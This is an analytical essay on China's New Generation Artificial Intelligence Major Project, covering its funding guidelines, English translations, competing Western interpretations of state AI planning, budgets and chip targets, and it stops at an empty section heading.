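# Western Analysis and Translation of China's New Generation AI Major Project

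## The project, its guidelines and their English translations

China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Major Project is a state programme that pays universities, research institutes and companies to do AI research. It carries out part of the national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Research teams compete for its grants by answering published calls, which list the problems the government wants solved and the results it expects. Most of what English readers know about the programme comes from translations of the 2017 plan, which is much more general than the calls.

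### From the plan to a call for proposals

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) calls for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also orders a Major Project and places it at the centre of a "1+N" cluster, where "1" is the Major Project and "N" is the AI research already under way in other state programmes.

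The Major Project belongs to Science and Technology Innovation 2030, a group of large state research programmes that also covers fields such as new materials. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued the project's first call in October 2018. Such calls are known in English as guidelines (申报指南). The 2020 edition, 科技部's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, opens with a line tying it to the 2017 plan. Its five research fields are the ones the plan lists for 2020: big-data intelligence, cross-media intelligence, swarm intelligence, hybrid human-machine intelligence and autonomous systems. An implementation scheme comes between the plan and the guidelines, and MOST cites it by name in its notice for the 2021 round, 科技部 (2021).

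Several other Chinese AI programmes and policies have names similar to the Major Project's, but their funding and targets are not evidence about it. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) runs its own research programme on explainable and generalizable AI methods and publishes a yearly guide, most recently *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026). In the New Generation AI pilot zones, which MOST began to designate in 2019, local governments try out AI applications and rules. "AI Plus" is a policy for spreading AI through the economy. *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题* (Backer, 2025) translates the title of the policy's main document as the State Council's "Opinions" on deepening the "Artificial Intelligence+" Action. *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2025), a report from China's internet information centre, quotes that year's Government Work Report on the policy's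 aims, which include the wide use of large models.

### How a guideline works

The 2020 guidelines contain 22 tasks in four directions: five in basic theory, eleven in common key technologies, one in sensing and chips, and five in applications for the economy and society. The subjects range from spiking neural networks (which imitate the pulses of biological neurons) to tumour imaging, factory scheduling and the machine marking of school exams.

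Each task has a paragraph of research content (研究内容), which describes the problem and the methods to try, and a paragraph of assessment targets (考核指标), which sets out what the team must deliver. For exam marking, the winning team has to analyse page layouts with at least 99% accuracy, read handwriting and formulas with at least 96%, and get the system into regular use in ten or more schools. The theory tasks are less specific. In the one on advanced machine learning, whose project leader must have been born in 1980 or later, applicants choose part of the subject and propose their own targets. The state therefore plans applied work in much more detail than theoretical work, a difference that is lost when the programme is described only as "state-directed".

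For every other task, a team must cover all of the research content and meet all of the targets. MOST normally supports one project per task. It supports two when the top two applications score about the same and take clearly different technical routes, then compares their progress after a first stage to decide how to proceed. Four of the theory tasks can have up to four small projects each and the machine-learning task up to ten, so the whole call can support at most 60 projects. The central budget was 560 million yuan, and applicants for most tasks also had to provide matching funds.

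Under MOST's 2021 notice, a team first wrote a preliminary application of about 3,000 characters and found a sponsor from a fixed list that included provincial science departments. A specialist agency then held a paper review and kept three to four applications for each project it meant to fund. The remaining teams had 30 days to write a full application, which the project leader defended before experts by video link. If a task drew no more teams than there were places, the agency stopped the process and MOST reconsidered the task for a later call.

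Under the same notice, experts who helped write the implementation scheme or that year's guidelines may not apply. The rule is meant to prevent conflicts of interest, but it also shows that researchers help draft the tasks, so a task is not simply an order from officials to scientists.

### What changed between draft and final text

A draft of the 2020 guidelines also survives, so readers can see what the drafters changed. Northwest University in Xi'an and the Beijing Institute of Technology each host a copy of the draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*. It has 22 tasks, like the final text.

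Task 1.1 is about neural networks inspired by the brain's structure and function. The draft required teams to build a model with at least about a million neurons, but the final text requires only a "large-scale" (大规模) model. The final text also omits a line on using recordings across the cortex to work out how neural circuits operate. Both versions require an order-of-magnitude gain in performance under noise and an order-of-magnitude cut in the labelled data needed for a given performance.

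Anyone quoting the draft would therefore report a target for model size that MOST never adopted. The draft's "a million neurons" is also easy to misread as a count of parameters, which people usually use to compare large models. Parameters are mostly the weights on connections between neurons, and a network generally has far more of them than neurons. The phrase is thus little evidence of how the drafters viewed the large language models of the time.

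Other targets moved both ways, so the change doesn't look like part of a general softening. The number of schools for exam marking fell from 100 to ten, and the number of care homes and other sites for household robots fell from 100 to 20. But the number of large databases of product defects in the task on visual inspection in factories rose from three to ten, and the number of kinds of vehicle in the drone-swarm task rose from two to three. For financial risk, a vague demand for real-time queries became a limit of one second. Reviewers seem to have gone through the tasks one at a time, though neither text gives reasons for the changes.

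MOST moved one task, on AI *anquan* (a word that covers both safety and security), from basic theory in the draft to common key technologies, where applicants must find matching funds. The task's title now refers to a verification "platform" instead of verification "models".

### Who translated what

DigiChina published the standard English text of the 2017 plan, *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), on 1 August 2017, twelve days after the State Council released the original. DigiChina, a translation and analysis project, was then at the think tank New America and later moved to Stanford University. The translators were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School's China centre, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania.

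The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research institute on China, later put the same translation on its own site as *In Their Own Words*. The institute credits the DigiChina team, but readers could still mistake a citation to the Air Force page for a second, independent reading. Comparing the two versions cannot reveal a translator's mistake, because they are the same translation.

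In 2017, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, an American non-profit, published an independent translation of the plan by Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo. When a point depends on the exact English wording, readers can check DigiChina's text against this version.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated related documents from MOST and NSFC. One of them, *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, belongs to the separate NSFC programme. It is easy to mistake for a Major Project guideline because it is a yearly call for AI research projects from a Chinese state funder, and its title contains both "Major" and "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence". CSET's PDF edition correctly notes that NSFC sits under MOST, which may add to the confusion.

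Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has published the ChinAI newsletter since 2018. He mostly translates writing by Chinese journalists, scholars and people in industry, so ChinAI is a better source for Chinese debate about AI than for the wording of funding calls.

There is no known English translation of the Major Project's own guidelines, though a government office or a consultancy may well have made one for its own use. Anyone checking a claim about the tasks or their targets will probably have to work from the Chinese text.

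### "Next" and "New"

DigiChina first translated the plan's name as "Next Generation". In October 2018, Webster added a note to the translation explaining that the name had been changed to "New Generation" to match DigiChina's other work and that the rest of the text was unchanged. Not everyone adopted the new name consistently. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, for example, uses "New" in its headline and "Next" in the text below it.

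The Chinese term is 新一代, literally "new generation". The plan uses it for AI that is already arriving, and lists deep learning among its features. "Next generation" is 下一代, the term in the title of the NSFC programme, which aims to develop methods that overcome the weaknesses of deep learning. Chinese therefore has two terms where the older English usage has one. The difference in meaning is modest, but the practical problem is larger, because "Next Generation" makes two separate funding programmes sound like one.

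NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) is a notice about the Major Project, but a reader who knew only CSET's translation could reasonably think it was about the NSFC programme.

### *Anquan*: safety or security

English speakers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents and unintended harm) from security (protection from attackers and other hostile forces). Chinese uses 安全 (*anquan*) for both. The table shows phrases from the State Council's original Chinese plan (国务院, 2017) alongside English translations by Creemers and colleagues.

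| Chinese | DigiChina's English | Context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 维护国家安全 | "protect national security" | why major countries promote AI |
| 安全风险挑战 | "safety risks and challenges" | harms that AI may bring |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | how AI should develop |
| 安全可控 | "secure and controllable" | how applications should work |
| 安全评估和管控能力 | "security assessment and control capabilities" | a goal for 2025 |
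| 社会安全运行 | "social security operations" | what AI should monitor |

The first row is unambiguous. The term in the last row will make English readers think of pensions, but it refers to public safety and order. In the middle rows, the translators had to choose between "safe" and "secure" for the same Chinese word, 安全. English readers will associate "safe, reliable, and controllable" and "secure and controllable" with different literatures. There is a good argument for "secure", since 安全可控 is a stock phrase in Chinese technology policy and often implies independence from foreign suppliers. But the plan does not distinguish between the two uses.

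The 2025 goal matters most for anyone interested in AI risk. The Chinese can mean either "security assessment", which suggests checking for leaks, hackers or forbidden content, or "safety assessment", which suggests testing whether a system behaves dangerously. DigiChina's choice of noun therefore cannot show whether the plan promised safety testing of AI.

The same ambiguity appears in the guidelines, though their technical detail often resolves it. In a 2020 task on cars that share control with a human driver, *anquan* means road safety. In a 2021 task on machine learning with private data, it means data security. The 2020 task on AI *anquan* uses both senses in one paragraph, which covers defences against malicious inputs and the verification of safety-critical (安全攸关) systems. By 2026 the word also covers a task on scientific models that invent citations. Counting how often *anquan* appears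 in Chinese funding documents therefore shows very little about how much the state cares about AI safety in the English sense, and the targets under each heading are better evidence.

### Access to the later calls

The tasks of the 2020 and 2021 rounds are available online in Chinese. MOST marked the 2021 notice for public release and attached the guidelines, which describe 21 tasks in detail, including the speed and power consumption it expected of a training chip. The later calls are harder to find.

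In November 2025 the project's office opened applications for its first batch of projects that year. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) gives the application period as 7 to 30 November. It also gives the rules for foreign scientists, who may lead projects if a mainland institution employs them. It has no list of tasks, and none has surfaced elsewhere.

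The next call came in June 2026. The office attached the guidelines to its notice, which the science news site ScienceNet reprinted in 科学网's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项第一批公开项目申报指南发布* (2026). Outsiders can read the task list in 新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, which is openly available on South China Agricultural University's website with the university's watermark on the pages. NYU Shanghai told its researchers to log in to the online system or write to its grants office for the full guide.

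The copy has four directions and only six tasks, all about AI for scientific research. The largest task will support up to 18 projects to build AI agents for fields such as chemistry, drug discovery and high-energy physics. Its targets include a task success rate of 95%, 30,000 researchers as users, and at least five scientific breakthroughs. The other tasks cover scientific data, computing systems and ways to detect false claims in the output of scientific models. Projects run for two years, compared with three to five for the 2020 projects. The review is also shorter. Teams submit one full application and go to an oral defence if it passes a formal check.

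This list is probably only part of the programme. Teams must fit their results into larger platforms according to the requirements of a "lead responsible unit" (主责单位), which the project office does not name, but none of the six tasks is to build those platforms. One task includes a fallback in case a central data node is not ready in time, so another team must be building that node under some other arrangement. The title's reference to "open projects" (公开项目) also suggests that the list is partial. The six tasks are therefore very unlikely to be the state's whole AI research agenda for 2026.

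The programme's name has also changed, from "major project" (重大项目) in 2020 and 2021 to "national science and technology major project" (国家科技重大专项) now. There is good evidence that the new programme continues the old one. In the June 2026 notice, the office defines the new category to include the major projects of Science and Technology Innovation 2030. The call for the sister programme on new materials, *关于组织申报重点新材料研发及应用国家科技重大专项(科技创新2030重大项目)2026年度项目的通知* (2025), has both names in its title, with the old one in parentheses. The 2026 AI guidelines take their overall aims almost phrase for phrase from the 2017 plan's goals for 2030.

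None of the notices names the institution that runs the project office. In 2021, applicants phoned MOST's High Technology Research and Development Center in Beijing with questions. A government reorganisation in 2023 ended MOST's role in reviewing and managing individual research projects. The 2025 notice lists a contact at Shanghai's science commission, and the 2026 notice lists two numbers for the project office with Shanghai's area code, so the office almost certainly has staff in Shanghai. The city's science commission is the obvious candidate to run it, but the 2025 contact does not prove this, because provincial and municipal science departments also sponsor applications from their own areas.

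## Three readings of what the state plan does

Outside analysts have argued mostly about the 2017 plan and rarely about the guidelines. Some think the plan directs a national effort to lead the world in AI. Others think it is a signal that ministries and local officials compete to respond to. A third group thinks private companies lead and the state follows, and several in this group add that the spread of AI through the economy (diffusion) matters more than who invents it. The view that the state directs China's AI development is still common. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) lists "state-controlled" among the usual descriptions of China's path.

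### A national effort to lead

The four DigiChina translators disagreed about the plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), published the same day as their translation, gave three separate views of it. Elsa Kania took the plan most seriously as a programme of action. She argued that the talk of innovation might have stayed an aspiration if it were only rhetoric, but that the plan has a detailed research agenda and significant funding. She pointed to work that could change the direction of the field, such as brain-inspired AI, and to military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing research and resources between civilian and military organisations. She thought China might surpass the United States.

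Kania's forecast was conditional, and she reported the weaknesses that the plan's drafters admitted: no major original results, a lag in high-performance chips, and no systematic high-level design for research. The last probably supports her case, because a government that sees the lack of a central research design as a weakness is likely to want one, and the Major Project is the obvious place for it. CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, also put the plan at the core of China's AI strategy, and stressed the sustained attention that Xi Jinping and other top leaders had given AI.

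Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, another American think tank, goes further. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that the Party is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, as a state-directed project. He builds the case from a sequence of documents and institutions:

- The 2017 plan lists research on general and "generalizable" AI.
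- In October 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the uncharted parts of the field.
- In 2020 the Beijing city government, MOST and the education ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.
- In 2023 the city published measures on AGI that covered shared computing power, training data and research on large models.
- In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

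According to Johnson, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply the results at scale. He calls this the "new national system" (新型举国体制). A closer translation is "new whole-of-nation system", and *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an English-language article in 中国经贸聚焦, also described the plan's approach as "whole-of-nation". Johnson thinks the leadership wants frontier research for control of the technology and diffusion for growth and legitimacy, and sees each as helping the other. He denies that China must choose between them.

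The early links in this chain are the weakest. Johnson quotes two phrases from the 2017 plan. One is about "strong generalization" (强泛化能力), which in machine learning normally means doing well on data that a model hasn't seen. A system built for a single narrow task can do that. The other phrase contains the characters that now stand for AGI (通用人工智能), although Johnson later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. This phrase can mean either mathematical models of general AI or general mathematical models of AI, and it is one item in a very long list.

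Johnson's evidence from 2020 onwards is better, but much of it is local. Beijing, Inner Mongolia and Anhui all had AGI initiatives before the 2025 national policies he cites. He sees these places as testbeds for central goals, but the evidence would look much the same if local officials were pursuing their own ambitions. One of his footnotes also quotes the official account of Xi's April 2025 Politburo session on AI, which calls for an innovation system "led by enterprises".

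### A signal and a wish list

Rogier Creemers, in his part of the 2017 essay, wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot". The Moon programme had one clear test of success, whereas the AI plan has a great many goals and, he thought, little on how to reach them apart from spending money. He also thought some of its phrases were there to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. He compared the plan to "informatization", China's earlier drive to digitise government and the economy. Internet use spread fast and some companies did extremely well, but neglect of security and compatibility caused lasting problems. Creemers thought the government was serious about AI and expected it to commit considerable resources, but he doubted that the plan was coherent.

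In the same essay, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as a bid by MOST, a ministry in decline, to stay relevant by linking its other programmes to AI. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, also found signs of rivalry between MOST and other agencies. A 2016 AI plan had made four agencies, including MOST, responsible for developing the industry. The State Council's 2017 plan put its implementation office under MOST and did not mention the other three. That December, one of them, the industry ministry, issued its own three-year action plan.

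*How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), by Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo, gives the fullest account of the plan as a signal. Sheehan compared AI with China's high-speed railways, for which central officials drew up the network and state-owned companies mostly built it. Beijing also set a bold goal for AI, but private companies do most of the work. In English translation, the plan's headline goals take up 530 words and its list of tasks takes up 6,704. Sheehan called the list a "wish list" of hundreds of technologies, including smart fisheries and brain-inspired chips, that local officials could choose from.

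The Party promotes officials partly on performance, so the State Council's endorsement of AI gave them a new way to stand out. In response, a branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars of waste and corruption, and thought the leadership had accepted that in exchange for growth. He expected the method to work better for building an industry than for research breakthroughs, which money can't reliably produce. He named exceptions where the central government does direct the work, chiefly AI chips and military projects.

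A web page with the same title, author and date as Sheehan's 2018 article has entirely different wording and cites figures from 2023 and 2024, so it can't be the original. Its estimates of AI spending are not evidence of what Sheehan wrote. The quotations in The China Project's summary of the original, *China’s AI ‘wish list,’ and how it works*, match the MacroPolo text.

In a later essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Jeffrey Ding reported that provincial and local governments' share of public spending on science and technology rose from 48% in 2007–2011 to 59% in 2015–2016. By the end of 2018, more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies. That was a fast response to a plan only 17 months old, but policy documents are easy to produce, and counting them doesn't measure results.

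The centre still uses this method. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described "AI Plus" as mostly a rallying signal up to that summer. The centre shows what it wants, local governments and private investors fill in the gaps, and many projects fail while some succeed. But local officials can respond too eagerly, and MERICS, a German institute that studies China, has described local governments joining in even when they are short of cash. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan that the centre is now trying to stop local officials from wasting capital on badly planned data centres.

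### Companies first

In 2017, Triolo and Webster doubted that government scientists and planners would lead Chinese AI, because companies held the data and could pay for the best people. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) developed the point in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* by ranking the forces behind the rise in AI investment: first the big internet companies, then founders with technical training, many of them educated abroad, then a wave of newer entrepreneurs, and last, spin-offs from state research institutes.

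Triolo and Goodrich's best evidence is what the state chose to support. In November 2017 MOST named a "national team" of four companies: Alibaba for smart cities, Baidu for self-driving cars, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech recognition. All four were already doing this work. In 2018 the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning ministry, picked 14 AI projects to support. Triolo and Goodrich thought Alibaba's project would almost certainly have gone ahead without help, and that most of the other companies had ample private funding. They expected government purchases, especially for smart cities, to matter more than grants.

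Triolo and Goodrich saw a larger role for the state where China was behind, above all in basic theory and chips, and said a new national AI "megaproject" could quickly increase government support for research. According to Ding, the government had already added AI to its list of megaprojects in February 2017, five months before the plan, after the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed it. This became the Major Project, whose first call came out eight months after Triolo and Goodrich's paper. So when they concluded that industry would keep driving innovation in core technologies, the programme had not yet funded anything.

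### Ding's index

In 2018, Ding wanted to correct several myths about Chinese AI, including that the state ran it as a single top-down effort and that China was winning. To test the second, he built an "AI Potential Index", which splits AI capability into four drivers, estimates each country's share of the world total for each driver, and averages those shares.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China (%) | United States (%) |
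| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a major AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in them, 2012–2016; start-up funding, 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

China thus had about half the capability of the United States. Some people in the industry argued that China's lead in data would outweigh everything else, so Ding worked out how much weight data would need for the two countries to tie. China leads by 14.5 points on data and trails by a total of 76.1 on the other three drivers, so data would have to count for about 5.2 times as much as each of the others. (Ding says "over four times".)

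Ding called the index a first attempt, and its inputs are rough. Counting phone users mostly measures population. For the commercial sector, the index averages China's 6.6% share of investment from 2012 to 2016 with its 48% share of start-up funding in 2017, which hides how fast the sector was changing. The index was reasonable evidence against the claim that China was ahead in 2018, but it can't show whether officials or companies deserve the credit for China's position.

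### From invention to diffusion

Ding's later *China's AI Implementation Gap* criticises assessments that rely on top papers and investment in start-ups, which are close to the measures in his own index. He argues that diffusion capacity, a country's ability to get a new technology into use across its economy, matters more.

The argument depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries, and brings economic gains only after other inventions and new working methods have developed around it. Countries therefore benefit slowly, and the country that invents it may not benefit the most. Ding's main historical case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. In his account, it overtook its rivals more by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through nearly all of industry than by leading in the new electrical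 and chemical sectors.

Ding found China weak by this standard. It ranked 83rd in the world on a United Nations agency's index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. He also blamed censorship, data rules and a shortage of people trained to apply AI. Most of these figures are from before ChatGPT, so they are evidence of how China absorbed earlier technologies, and it is an inference that AI will follow the same pattern. Ding also noted that the gap between having AI and using it isn't unique to China.

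He has kept to this view. In December 2024, he called China a "fast follower" in AI in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). In a January 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he contrasted a decades-long "diffusion marathon" with the "innovation sprint" to AGI that many American security officials have in mind. He thought the United States was preparing for the wrong race, and that the Trump administration had done more harm than good to the country's capacity for diffusion.

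Recent reports on AI adoption in China conflict. The Wire China (2026) reported significantly lower use of AI in China than in the United States. A few months later, Fortune (2026) described swift and widespread adoption in almost every field. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that surveys contradict each other depending on what they count as adoption. If China succeeds at diffusion, Ding's forecast that it will struggle would be wrong, but his claim that diffusion decides national power could still be right.

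### Where the readings meet and part

These accounts overlap a good deal. Ding cites Sheehan with approval in his essay for Nesta, and it is plausible both that local officials compete to answer Beijing and that companies do most of the inventing. Sheehan, Triolo and Goodrich all accept that the state plays a bigger role in chips. Johnson and Ding partly address different questions, since Johnson writes about what the leadership wants and Ding about what the economy can absorb. The "AI Plus" policy can be read in either way. Johnson reads it as a commitment to AGI, while Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, treats it as a plan for diffusion.

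Of these analysts, only Ding has clearly changed position. He changed his measure of success but still holds that the state doesn't run Chinese AI from the top. Kania's later work has a more cautious tone. In Godement, Stanzel and colleagues, *The China dream goes digital*, the Chinese writers she examined still discuss catching up with the United States, but she was reporting their views and did not retract her own.

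The real disagreements are about facts, and the first is timing. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing in AI well before the plan was released in July 2017, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the release. This is evidence against the view that the plan started China's AI investment, but weaker evidence against crediting state planning in general, because Beijing had issued AI and robotics plans in 2016.

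Triolo and Goodrich thought companies very likely spent more on AI research than the government did, but they could only estimate this because the government published no total.

The effect of the state's plans also depends on which research topics it funds. The plans change little if the state mostly pays for what companies already do, as with the national team, but they could matter a great deal, even with a small budget, if it pays for work that the market neglects. The Major Project's guidelines are unusually good evidence on this because they name the tasks.

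Finally, the analysts differ over what local governments are doing when they fund AI. Johnson sees them as carrying out central policy, while Sheehan sees them as competing for the central government's attention. Triolo and Goodrich questioned how much difference some of these efforts would make. When the city of Beijing announced an AI park in its outlying Mentougou district, they expected companies to prefer places where the industry was already established.

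## Did state planning drive Chinese AI progress?

### How much money the state put in

MOST (科技部) budgeted 560 million yuan for the Major Project in 2020, or about 25 million yuan a task. The total was $80 million at 7 yuan to the dollar. MOST's first call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), was the largest, with 870 million yuan for 16 tasks.

| Call | Central budget (million yuan) | Tasks | Minimum matching funds per yuan of central money |
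| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 870 | 16 | 1 for key technologies, 2 for chips |
| 2020 | 560 | 22 | 2 for key technologies and applications, 1 for chips |
| 2021 | 534 | 21 | 2 for everything except theory, 4 for two farming tasks |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 | 2 for most tasks; none for theory, one science task and one on AI law |

These four calls add up to about 2.4 billion yuan, or $350 million. The budget shrank each time, even as AI became more important to the leadership.

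Even with matching funds, the total for 2020 was below 1.7 billion yuan, about $240 million, unless teams brought more than the minimum. If every task had needed two yuan of outside money for each central yuan, teams would have added 1,120 million yuan to the 560 million, making 1,680 million. The required amount was lower because the theory tasks had no stated requirement and the chip task needed only one yuan for each central yuan. Some of the outside money was probably public too. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the rules for such projects generally call for matching funds from local government departments.

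Private investors were by then putting billions of dollars a year into Chinese AI companies. 斯坦福HAI's *人工智能指数2021年度报告* (2021), the Chinese edition of Stanford University's annual AI survey, reports that private AI investment also grew in 2020 despite the pandemic. Much of the investment in a company pays for sales and offices rather than research. Even so, the Major Project could have matched these companies' research spending only if they spent a very small share of the investment on research.

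The project was also a small part of public spending on AI R&D. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper by Acharya and Arnold (2019), estimated the total for 2018 by applying AI's estimated share to the finance ministry's figures for all government research. Acharya and Arnold put that share at 1–3% for basic research, after searching the grants of the National Natural Science Foundation. They settled on 3–10% for applied research and development, after reading 40 calls from another large programme, the National Key R&D Programs. Of the 594 sub-projects in those calls, 22 were about AI on a strict definition and 85 on a generous one. Acharya and Arnold then added a rough figure for military research, based on science spending that the ministry does not itemise.

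Acharya and Arnold's estimate was $2.0–8.4 billion, with "very low certainty". They asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude, which was a few billion dollars and very probably not tens of billions. Much larger figures had spread after a US Air Force general forecast in 2018 that China's spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. The general did not limit the forecast to research or to public money, and published no method.

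The Major Project's 2018 budget comes to 290 million yuan a year if spread over three years, the shortest time a project could run. That is about 2% of the lowest total that Acharya and Arnold thought plausible.

Colvin and colleagues, at an American research institute that advises the government on science policy, used a stricter definition. They counted a project only if AI was its main subject, which is the rule US agencies use for their own budgets. Many projects with "artificial intelligence" in their descriptions had little to do with it, and only 0.7% of the money in the National Key R&D Programs met the definition. If the same share held for all applied research and development, the largest part of CSET's estimate would fall to less than a quarter of its lower bound. Colvin and colleagues would object to that calculation, because they think nobody can make a credible national estimate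 when the programmes with usable data cover only about a tenth of China's non-military government research.

Western analysts found at least $138 million in central grants for AI in 2018, including $82 million from the Major Project. The $82 million figure assumes that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) split the project's budget evenly among its tasks. The project was tiny compared with all public research spending, but it may well have been the largest identifiable source of central grants specifically for AI.

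Much more state money was supposed to flow through guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds. By the end of 2018, governments had announced over a thousand of them, with a total target of more than $1.7 trillion across all industries. Using generous assumptions, Acharya and Arnold calculated that the funds might have invested $2–8 billion in AI businesses that year, but they suspected that the true figure was lower. Funds often failed to raise what they announced, and managers had good reasons to prefer safe, established companies. But in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Singer and Sheehan note that government funds were more spread out geographically than private ones, which clustered near the coast.

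Local governments set up most of these funds, so the spending evidence supports Sheehan's reading of the plan as a signal more than the idea that it was a centrally directed research effort. It also fits the view that companies came first.

### Whether the planners chose the right research

A small budget could still have influenced the field's direction if it funded the right ideas early. The 2020 theory tasks are a fair test of this because teams did not need matching funds and planners could look beyond what companies wanted.

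Two of the five tasks were on neural networks modelled on the brain, one of them on spiking networks. A third, on cognitive computing, covered common sense, intuitive reasoning and causal analysis. Learning from small samples came up in several places. The only chip task that year was also brain-inspired and required teams to build a chip with more than 200,000 artificial neurons and 20 million connections.

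The advances of the next few years came mainly from training large but fairly conventional neural networks on enormous amounts of text, not from any of this. The resulting language models can often learn a new task from a handful of examples, which is what the planners wanted from small-sample research, but they acquired that ability by first training on far more data.

The fourth theory task came closer. It called for "general language models" (通用语言模型) and methods of generating text, but it gave a large role to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the links between them, and emphasized working with limited text. The task was also small. If it received an average share of the budget and MOST funded the maximum of four projects, each project got about 6 million yuan, or less than $1 million. That could pay for useful research, but not for training a leading model.

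The planners did better later, when they chose a good subject and set a concrete target. In July 2021, when coding assistants based on language models were only just appearing, the Ministry of Science and Technology published a software task that called for systems that write code. Developers were to accept more than 40% of what the systems produced.

In August 2022, more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the ministry called for work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. 科技部's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022) is marked as visible only to registered users, but a copy with Peking University's watermark is online. It offered up to eight one-year projects, with further support for the best. Teams had to:

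- support training of models with over 100 billion parameters;
- run the training on a cluster of a thousand nodes using Chinese chips;
- release their methods under a permissive open-source licence;
- take part in common tests on a platform that the Major Project designated.

Another task that year was to compress models with over a trillion parameters by 90%, with less than 1% loss of accuracy. Chinese planners were therefore paying attention to large models before ChatGPT, but they were following industry. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and industry had already passed the 2022 target when it was set.

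The pattern favours the view that companies led China's AI progress. In 2020 the programme mostly backed research that companies neglected, which is a sensible use of public money, but that research did not drive the progress that followed. When the programme turned to large models, companies were already building them. This is fairly good evidence that the brain-inspired projects don't explain how Chinese AI caught up. It doesn't prove they were a mistake, because basic research can take decades to produce results.

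### Chips

The 2021 call set unusually hard numerical targets for a chip to train AI models. The chip had to perform at least 800 trillion operations a second (800 teraflops) at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI training, while using no more than 300 watts. It also had to work in groups of eight and in systems of at least 128 nodes, and support at least four software frameworks, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore.

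Another government call from the same year, *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2021), specified a training chip by 2023 with 128 teraflops at the same precision and a power draw of up to 400 watts. The Major Project's target was six times the speed at three-quarters of the power. Nvidia's A100, the leading training chip at the time, offered 312 teraflops at 400 watts. Its successor, the H100, reached about 990 teraflops in 2022 but needed up to 700 watts. The Major Project's target was therefore well beyond the state of the art anywhere, at least in efficiency.

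The guidelines set targets for chips but don't show how close any team came to meeting them. China was still short of high-end chips four years later, and Singer and Sheehan reported in mid-2025 that the shortage might be delaying DeepSeek's next model. In DigiChina's 2026 forum, Kendra Schaefer called advanced chipmaking an engineering problem and thought the state could do little more to speed up the research.

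The state's effect on demand has been more visible. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes several measures in the same forum. The finance ministry proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when agencies compare bids. Energy subsidies reportedly cut power costs by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's and Cambricon's chips because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Alibaba has shipped hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design.

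Chips provide the best evidence of a strong state role, as most of the analysts expected. But purchasing rules and subsidies seem to have mattered more than research grants, and American export controls gave Chinese companies a powerful reason to buy at home. The effects of Chinese policy and the export controls are hard to separate because Beijing strengthened its policy in response to the controls.

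### Whether progress followed policy

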